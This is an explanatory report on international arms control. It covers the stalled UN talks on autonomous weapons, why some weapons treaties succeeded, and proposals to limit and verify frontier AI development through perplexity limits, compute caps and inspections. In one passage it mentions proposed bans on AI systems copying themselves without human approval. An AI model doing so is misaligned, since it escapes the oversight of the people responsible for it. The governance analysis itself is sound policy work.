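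By the next review conference, in December 2021, 68 states had called for new law. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that the conference agreed to continue discussions but not to start negotiations. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, already thought that substantial progress was possible only outside the CCW.

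In May 2023 the experts agreed that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of these weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Later that year CCW members gave the group until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". That wording let the group draft the contents of a treaty without any member acknowledging that a treaty was the aim.

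Russia used the consensus rule to disrupt the CCW's annual meetings. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so delegates met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate and mostly approved dates for the next year.

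The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Turkey had said it would join on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Although the report included no inspections, Turkey also insisted that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data, the kind of transparency inspections would need.

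### The General Assembly votes

Supporters of a treaty have shown their numbers in the General Assembly. Its disarmament committee has voted on the subject every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York and faster work in the CCW |
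| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" |

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but in October 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, as Løvold reported.

These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. The 2026 resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it. A better measure is the number of states that support a binding instrument. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The group is large but does not include the leading military powers.

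### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the next morning. In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

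*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to begin with a procedural fight over letting observers such as the European Union speak. The next day, Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. Delegates cancelled some formal meetings and talked informally behind closed doors, which let the discussion continue but excluded observers. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

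A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. According to Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty campaign group Lex International, the wording then changed as follows.

| Time | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "protocol" by 2028 | The result would be a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Square brackets marked all the main terms as disputed |
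| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law, adding rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" | Some provisions could be voluntary |
| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol disappeared |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer said that anything would be binding |
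| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared |

Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no argument in the room could have changed Russia's position. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the other side kept making concessions because it feared leaving with nothing. On Friday Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had said publicly that no deal would be terrible for the world, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). His appeal was honest, but Russia could also see from it how much its opponents would give up to avoid failure.

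The change of wording had less legal effect than one might expect from the long argument over it. Even with a mandate to negotiate a protocol, Russia could have blocked the finished text in 2028, and no state would have had to join. But the final mandate lets a reluctant government delay without rejecting a treaty, because the experts can spend two years drafting before the parties have to agree by consensus whether the result is binding.

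### Who opposed a treaty?

Russia and the United States have both said they prefer voluntary guidelines. Russia's opposition was more visible in November because Russia refused the last drafts, so the United States did not have to object.

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but a narrow one. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few generals would want a weapon that their own side could not stop, so China would give up very little by banning only weapons with all five characteristics.

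The Europeans were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the group of seven, while Britain resisted binding rules, as did Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and voluntary parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol. However, BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a summary of a *Guardian* report, lists France and Germany among the states that resisted binding rules. Both accounts can be true, since France and Germany were willing to sign something but not to promise a treaty in advance.

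Reports also differ on what the conference achieved. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired it, announced a "significant step forward", while Swissinfo called the outcome a minimal consensus, as Ziegler records. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the *Guardian*'s view that the talks on a treaty mandate had collapsed. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, the chair told reporters that the coming work would settle which weapons to ban and which to regulate. That forecast was optimistic, because delegates had just deleted the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

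The less favourable accounts are more accurate. States replaced their existing mandate to formulate elements of an instrument with one to elaborate an instrument. They gained a 2028 deadline and the possibility of a protocol. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

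### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons. This is true, but the law does not specify how long a drone may search for targets unsupervised, or over how large an area. One army might allow ten minutes and another ten days, and both could claim to comply. The ICRC adds that clear rules would help weapons makers avoid expensive redesigns.

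A treaty would settle this only if it set definite limits. The experts' phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" leaves nearly as much room for interpretation as the existing law. The case for new law is stronger for attacks on people, because no existing rule forbids a machine from selecting and killing a lawful combatant. Governments that think this is wrong in itself need a new rule to prohibit it.

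Some governments and weapons developers also expect autonomous weapons to be more precise and harm fewer civilians. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and it might identify a radar more reliably than a tired soldier. The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced wars of recent years have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. This is weak evidence about autonomy, because much of the destruction came from weapons that people aimed. A better answer is that the possible benefit to civilians is an argument against banning all autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's proposal would still allow them to attack radars and tanks.

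The hardest objection to answer is that rivals would not comply. If two armies promised to have a person approve every target and one then jammed the other's radio links, the other's drones would be useless unless they were allowed to choose targets on their own. The jammed army could allow this secretly, because a drone's wreckage would rarely show whether someone had approved the strike. The army's own records might show it, but few governments would hand them over during a war.

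Supporters point out that states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely, and that the ban included no inspections. But armies had little need for a laser that only blinded people, whereas jamming gives them a strong reason to want autonomy. Cheating is less of a worry with a ban on unpredictable weapons, since commanders already want to avoid a weapon that might attack their own troops. States could therefore most easily trust each other to keep the parts of the proposal that would least change what armies do.

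In November, Russia and the United States objected to any binding rules. Both are developing these weapons, and the Pentagon had begun setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Verification did not decide the outcome, since the drafts included no inspections and the delegates never got far enough to argue about them.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Outside the CCW, governments have made several voluntary promises about military AI. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, about sixty governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a short call for responsible use. The United States also published its own political declaration there. Under it, states should review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. More than fifty states have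 endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not.

About sixty governments supported a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, this time without China. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration. China and the United States did not.

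These texts may encourage good habits, such as testing and legal review, but none bans a weapon or includes a way to check what states do. Support has also declined as relations between governments have worsened. The United States argued for voluntary guidelines in Geneva nine months after it declined to endorse a voluntary declaration in Spain, so it may object to more than legal obligations.

### A treaty without the military powers

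Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, at their own conference or through the General Assembly. Others did this for landmines, and Løvold thinks these governments now have to do the same. They could decide by vote, finish within a year or two, and restore the ban on targeting people that the experts' draft left out. If about a hundred states joined, they could refuse to buy or host the banned weapons, and manufacturers would lose some customers.

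Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a separate treaty, and China probably would too. Countries facing one of them would have to accept limits that their likely enemy had not, which would make joining a hard choice for states on Russia's border. The treaty might also give the military powers an excuse to stop talking in Geneva, though this would be a small loss because they have conceded so little there.

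Credible negotiations on such a treaty would let supporters refuse a weak CCW text even before the treaty was finished. In November they had no alternative to the CCW talks, so they accepted almost any wording that kept those talks alive. The new mandate makes an alternative harder to organise, because any government unsure about leaving the CCW can now say it is waiting for the experts' report in 2028.

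## Which obstacles separate the failures from the treaties that succeeded?

An obstacle helps to explain why negotiations failed only if it was missing, or much weaker, where governments succeeded, so the failures have to be compared with the successes. All seven technologies have civil uses, for example, but that alone does not explain the failures, because the chemicals that go into chemical weapons have civil uses too, and governments managed to ban those weapons.

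### How governments reached five agreements

Work on a treaty against chemical weapons began in Geneva in the early 1970s and moved slowly for two decades. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* lists what had changed by 1992. The Cold War was over, the INF Treaty had set a precedent for inspections, and Iraq had used chemical weapons widely in its war with Iran. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), the negotiators knew that interest might soon fade. They finished in September 1992, and 130 countries signed in January 1993. Members must destroy their stocks, report on chemicals that also have civil uses, and let inspectors into chemical plants. They must also stop selling some of these chemicals to countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a commercial reason to join.

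Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. By 1995 at least eight countries, including China, Russia and the United States, were researching them, but nobody was mass-producing them yet, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995). American military lawyers had concluded that blinding soldiers on purpose was legal, and Human Rights Watch described the United States as one of the main opponents of a ban. The United States changed its policy weeks before a CCW conference in Vienna, which adopted the ban in October 1995. The protocol covers only the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

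The Vienna conference did not finish its other main task, tightening the rules on landmines, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one outside the CCW. They agreed on a treaty in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December. China, Russia and the United States never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left, citing the threat from Russia.

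The treaty against hostile changes to the environment followed a secret American programme to make rain over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War. After the press and Congress exposed it, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1975, and the treaty opened for signature in 1977. It bans hostile uses with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" but does not restrict research. Neither superpower gave up much, because nobody knew how to produce a hurricane or an earthquake on demand.

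The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Scientists had warned since 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985, British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, gave poorer countries ten more years, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, began supporting international limits in 1986, partly because limits in the United States alone would have helped its foreign competitors.

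### Seven possible obstacles

The failed cases suggest seven obstacles:

1. Checking exposes secrets that a government or company has good reason to keep.
2. Civil and military uses look alike. For pathogens and ozone-destroying chemicals, the equivalent problem is telling harmful uses from harmless ones.
3. One side is ahead, or hopes to be.
4. The civil value is large, so a limit could cost ordinary users a lot.
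5. One state can veto the text in the forum that is handling it.
6. Past cheating has destroyed trust.
7. No disaster has yet frightened everyone.

In the table, 0 means an obstacle was absent or negligible, 1 means it was moderate, and 2 means it was strong. The scores describe each obstacle as it stood before negotiators found any way around it.

| Case | Secrets | Uses look alike | One side ahead | Civil value | Veto | Past cheating | No disaster yet |
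|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed:** aviation, 1932–34 | 2: Britain feared exposing its weakness | 2: airliners could carry bombs | 2: Germany meant to rearm | 1: airlines were still small | 0: committees voted | 1: France suspected secret German rearmament | 1: earlier air raids were small |
| **Failed:** atomic energy, 1946 | 2: a survey could have guided bombers | 2: the same plants serve both uses | 2: only the United States had the bomb | 1: high hopes, but no power stations | 2: Security Council | 0: no earlier nuclear deal | 0: Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
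| **Failed:** weapons in space, since 1978 | 2: satellites do much other military work | 2: a repair satellite could attack | 2: the United States wants orbital defences | 2: communications and navigation | 2: consensus rule | 1: Soviet breaches of other treaties | 2: no state has destroyed another's satellite |
| **Failed:** biological inspections, 1995–2001 | 2: biodefence and drug-company secrets | 2: vaccine plants could make weapons | 1: an American lead, but only in biodefence | 2: medicines and food | 2: consensus rule | 2: Soviet and Iraqi programmes | 1: deaths at Sverdlovsk, but no epidemic |
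| **Failed:** cyber weapons, since 1998 | 2: showing the code ruins the weapon | 2: spying and sabotage share tools | 2: an early American lead | 1: security testers need similar tools | 2: consensus rule | 2: states ignored voluntary norms | 2: no attack has caused mass deaths |
| **Failed:** dangerous pathogen experiments, since 2012 | 1: some company and defence secrets | 2: routine and dangerous work overlap | 0: a leak could harm every country | 1: disputed medical benefits | 0: no treaty talks to block | 1: the dispute over COVID-19 | 1: a pandemic of disputed origin |
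| **Failed:** autonomous weapons, since 2014 | 2: software reveals how weapons work | 2: an update can remove human approval | 2: Russia and the United States want them | 1: limits would mostly spare civil drones | 2: consensus rule | 1: disputes over other treaties | 2: limited use so far |
| **Agreed:** chemical weapons, 1993 | 2: trade secrets and military sites | 2: an ink solvent can become mustard gas | 0: both superpowers were giving them up | 2: a very large industry | 2: consensus rule | 1: Iraq broke the ban on use | 0: gas attacks in two major wars |
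| **Agreed:** blinding lasers, 1995 | 1: checks would reveal other military lasers | 1: permitted lasers can also blind | 1: several programmes, but little need | 0: the ban spares civil lasers | 2: consensus rule | 0: no earlier laser deal | 2: very few known victims |
| **Agreed:** landmines, 1997 | 0: simple weapons | 0: no civil use | 1: some armies relied on them | 0: none | 0: supporters left the CCW | 1: earlier rules had failed | 0: thousands of victims a year |
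| **Agreed:** hostile changes to the environment, 1977 | 0: large effects would be visible | 2: farmers also seed clouds | 0: no useful weapon | 1: rainmaking for farms | 1: a consensus body, then a vote | 0: no earlier deal | 2: an outcry, but no disaster |
| **Agreed:** ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | 0: production figures were enough | 0: every use did the same harm | 1: rivalry over substitutes | 2: refrigeration, foams and sprays | 0: no single state could block it | 0: no earlier limits | 1: ozone loss, but no known victims |

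Five of the seven obstacles were strong in at least one case where a treaty succeeded, so none of the five is enough on its own to prevent a treaty. Negotiators on chemical weapons faced four of them: secrets, similar civilian and military uses, a valuable industry and a veto. The fifth, the lack of a disaster, did not prevent the agreements on lasers and environmental warfare.

Civil value explains the least, since it was strong in two of the seven failures and two of the five successes. A large industry need not prevent an agreement. DuPont's position suggests that a company that expects regulation at home may want its foreign competitors to face the same rules.

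Past cheating was not a strong obstacle in any of the five successes, but the superpowers have made deals despite it. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out that the Soviet Union violated both the ABM Treaty and SALT II, the 1979 missile agreement, and did not resolve these violations until 1989, two years after it signed the INF Treaty.

The obstacle that best separates the failures from the successes is a country's lead in the technology, or its hope of gaining one. This obstacle was strong in five of the failures and in none of the successes. But it does not always decide the outcome. The interwar naval treaties fixed unequal fleets, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Efforts to agree on biological weapons inspections failed even though no country openly sought an advantage in the banned weapons.

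Combinations of obstacles explain more than single obstacles do. In six of the seven failures, checking compliance would have exposed important secrets, and permitted uses looked like forbidden ones. Among the successes, both were true only of chemical weapons. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's wider comparison of 24 technologies. The exception among the failures is research on dangerous pathogens, where the obstacles were no worse than in some successes, but governments had no agreed limit to negotiate.

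The successful treaties also tended to require less of their members. Those on lasers and environmental warfare did not restrict research or require routine inspections. The landmine treaty required more, but the largest military powers did not join. An autonomous weapons treaty without those powers would probably count as only a partial success.

Twelve cases are too few to test seven obstacles and all their combinations, and the scores depend on the judgement of someone who knows how each case ended. Lowering the score for chemical secrets from 2 to 1 would make exposure of secrets look like an almost perfect explanation for failure. The cases also influenced each other, so they provide less evidence than twelve independent ones would. The INF Treaty made inspections easier to accept in the chemical talks, and the chemical treaty then encouraged governments to try the same for biological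 weapons, as Ward notes. Campaigners now cite the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, as in Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The chemical weapons treaty and the protocol on biological inspections are the most similar pair of success and failure. Both had to cover weapons that governments could make with ordinary commercial equipment, and negotiators took much of the protocol's text from the chemical treaty.

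After the First World War, some American chemical companies successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Public anger over the use of napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in the Vietnam War later convinced the industry that military work could ruin its reputation. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began supporting a chemical weapons treaty in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that the companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted to help write the rules, and they expected that opposing a ban would look very bad.

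American negotiators invited the association to advise them that year, as Tucker (1998) describes in *Strengthening the BWC*. In 1989 diplomats from the talks met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity at a conference in Canberra. Two years later the industry asked for wider inspections than the draft treaty required. The draft concentrated on plants that handled certain listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The companies proposed random inspections of any plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden and make cheating harder. Negotiators accepted part of this proposal. The American government liked the idea at first but later resisted it, because routine inspectors might have gained access to sensitive military sites.

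The companies' main worry was industrial espionage. To protect their secrets, the treaty's "managed access" rules let the host cover equipment or lock away documents, but the host must try to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. At plants making the most common listed chemicals, inspectors give five days' notice and stay for no more than a day.

Early experience with inspections was encouraging. Congress's auditors visited seven American companies that had been inspected, and all seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), the record of a September 2000 hearing. The companies reported costs of about $6,000 to $107,000. A Defense Department official testified that the department had hosted 270 inspections and other monitoring visits without any known leak of sensitive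 information. Seven companies is a small sample, and a company might not notice what an inspector had learned, but nothing had gone badly enough to turn the industry against the treaty.

### Why drug companies resisted them

Drug companies accepted some inspections. Their American trade association, PhRMA, supported ratifying the chemical weapons treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper by members of PhRMA and FAS (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), reported that both groups accepted yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about visits to plants that had not been accused of a violation. FAS considered these visits essential, while the industry thought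 they would endanger secrets and reputations for too little benefit.

Roger Majak, a Commerce Department official, told the hearing that biological secrets were harder to protect than chemical ones. In a chemical plant, the secret is often a catalyst or a production technique that the company can fairly easily hide from inspectors. In a biological plant, it may be the organism itself, and anyone who took a sample could grow more. Tucker cites a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin.

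Inspectors would also have learned less from a biological plant, because they could not have relied on comparing what goes in with what comes out. A militarily useful stock of mustard gas or sarin weighs many tons, but a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria could be enough for a weapon, and a 50-litre fermenter could produce them in weeks. Modern plants can sterilise their equipment within hours. An innocent company might also come under suspicion because many dangerous organisms occur naturally.

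The most important difference between the two cases seems to be that a chemical company could hide its secrets and still show inspectors enough to be useful. In biology, a sample could have told inspectors a great deal, but it could also have given away the company's most valuable property. The protocol left sampling out of routine visits, which made them less likely to catch anyone.

UN inspectors in Iraq found strong evidence without relying on samples. They checked records and discovered that Iraq could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria. But Iraq had been defeated, and the Security Council had given the inspectors far greater powers than any government would accept voluntarily.

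The American government also managed its relations with drug companies badly. In 1994 the State Department mishandled a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which made companies more wary of foreign inspectors. In 1998 the White House announced a new negotiating position without consulting PhRMA. Better consultation might have helped, since CSIS, a Washington research institute, later persuaded more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections.

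Even full support from the drug industry would probably not have saved the protocol, because the Defense and Energy departments also wanted weaker inspections, largely to protect biodefence and other military work. The chemical industry had been more willing than its own government to accept wide inspections, so companies' attitudes cannot fully explain why the chemical treaty succeeded or why the protocol failed.

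### Were the failures due to leaders and bad timing?

Each failure can also look like bad luck. Hitler took power in the middle of the aviation talks, Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and an American administration rejected the biological protocol six months after taking office. Perhaps the same proposals would have produced treaties under other leaders, or a few years earlier or later.

The good relations of the 1990s clearly helped the chemical weapons treaty, but they did not help negotiations on every technology equally. Within a few years governments agreed on chemical weapons, blinding lasers, landmines and nuclear tests, but not on weapons in space or inspections for biological weapons. The 1995 Vienna conference is an even closer comparison, because the same delegations, working under the same consensus rule, banned blinding lasers but could not agree on new rules for landmines,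 which armies already used widely.

Bad relations do not rule out an agreement either. Egel and Vaynman note that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty during a tense period and SALT I during a calmer one. New Soviet leaders made the INF Treaty possible by accepting inspections, but Reagan and Gorbachev reached no agreement on anti-satellite weapons.

American policy on several of these technologies has also stayed the same through many changes of president. Since 1990, administrations of both parties have declined to negotiate a treaty against weapons in space, and none has supported a treaty on cyber weapons since Russia raised the subject in 1998.

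The biological protocol is a better case for blaming particular leaders, because the Bush administration rejected it outright. But the Clinton administration had no agreed negotiating position for the first three years of the talks, and some developing countries "were no keener on a protocol than the United States", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Breakdown* reports that Jez Littlewood, who wrote an insider's history of the talks, thinks the text was further from completion than many later accounts claimed. A different president might well have continued the talks, but would still have faced the same trouble with secrets and detection.

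The argument that particular leaders were to blame is strongest for the two oldest failures, since neither Hitler nor Stalin was likely to accept workable inspections. For the newer technologies, the same objections have persisted through too many changes of government for bad luck with leaders to be the main explanation.

### What voluntary measures achieved

Where governments could not agree on a treaty, voluntary measures have worked best when they required little sacrifice and violations were easy to see. The flu researchers' halt and the pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests came closest to meeting both conditions. The cyber norms and the American–Chinese promise on trade secrets were harder to check, and neither seems to have restrained hackers for long. No voluntary measure, including the declarations on military AI, has led a major power to give up a weapon it considered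 important.

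## What limits on frontier AI have been proposed, and could anyone check them?

No binding agreement limits how capable an AI model may become or how much computing power a company may use to train one. Governments have signed several declarations and one treaty on AI since 2023. Specific proposals for limits have come mainly from campaigners, researchers and, since September 2026, the companies that build the models.

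### What governments have agreed

At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, promised to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds. Governments had been due to propose the shared thresholds by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that meeting dealt mostly with investment, and Britain and the United States declined to sign even its general declaration. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits of AI.

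The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue among governments. Neither covers military uses, and the panel may not prescribe policy. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel could still help governments agree on which AI abilities are dangerous. They never reached that kind of agreement about experiments on pathogens.

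The only treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It does not limit frontier AI, mainly because it protects people from harmful uses of AI, such as discrimination by public authorities, rather than restricting how capable a model may be. It also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

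In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" prohibitions by the end of 2026, and suggested, for example, bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human approval. The deadline is about to pass without an agreement.

When President Xi of China visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

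The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent describes it, the agreement goes further than the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean approving every strike or just switching the system on. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome even more vaguely.

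In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The dispute over chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

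### What the companies have proposed

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, proposed a plan to slow the rate at which AI models improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) calls for every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees and would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

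Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for American legislation including "speed limits" on AI systems building their own successors. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to chips. The offer is awkward because China would be accepting limits from a country that was still trying to slow its progress.

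On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, may become relative to humans. They made the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that OpenAI's essay does not name anyone outside the companies to check compliance.

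### Measuring a model by how well it predicts text

A limit on capability requires a way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The model reads a passage that was not in its training data and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next fragment. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

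A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as choosing between two equally likely answers. OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training. That loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

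A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. It still constrains a company that finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made much the same point in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for answers that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability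 index. The difference comes from training after the first stage. A limit on loss alone would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best models improved overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The limit may slow progress even less than this estimate suggests, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put all their effort into the later stages.

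The figures are also hard to compare, because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code. An outside evaluator could fix this by writing new code, keeping it secret and testing every company's models on it. A company could still submit a weaker model and hide its best one. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to know what all the company's large computers had been doing. Evaluators who work inside a company might learn this, but rival governments are unlikely to give each other that kind of access.

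### From counting chips to inspecting data centres

Most treaty proposals rely on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than the software running on them.

The most detailed draft treaty came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by China and the United States would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those of more than 10²². Anyone who owned a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training,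 because more efficient training would make the limits obsolete.

This ceiling is very low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model in 2024, on 2,048 chips in less than two months. V3 is now far behind the frontier. No government has adopted the draft. A higher limit would still need most of the same checks, starting at the chip factories.

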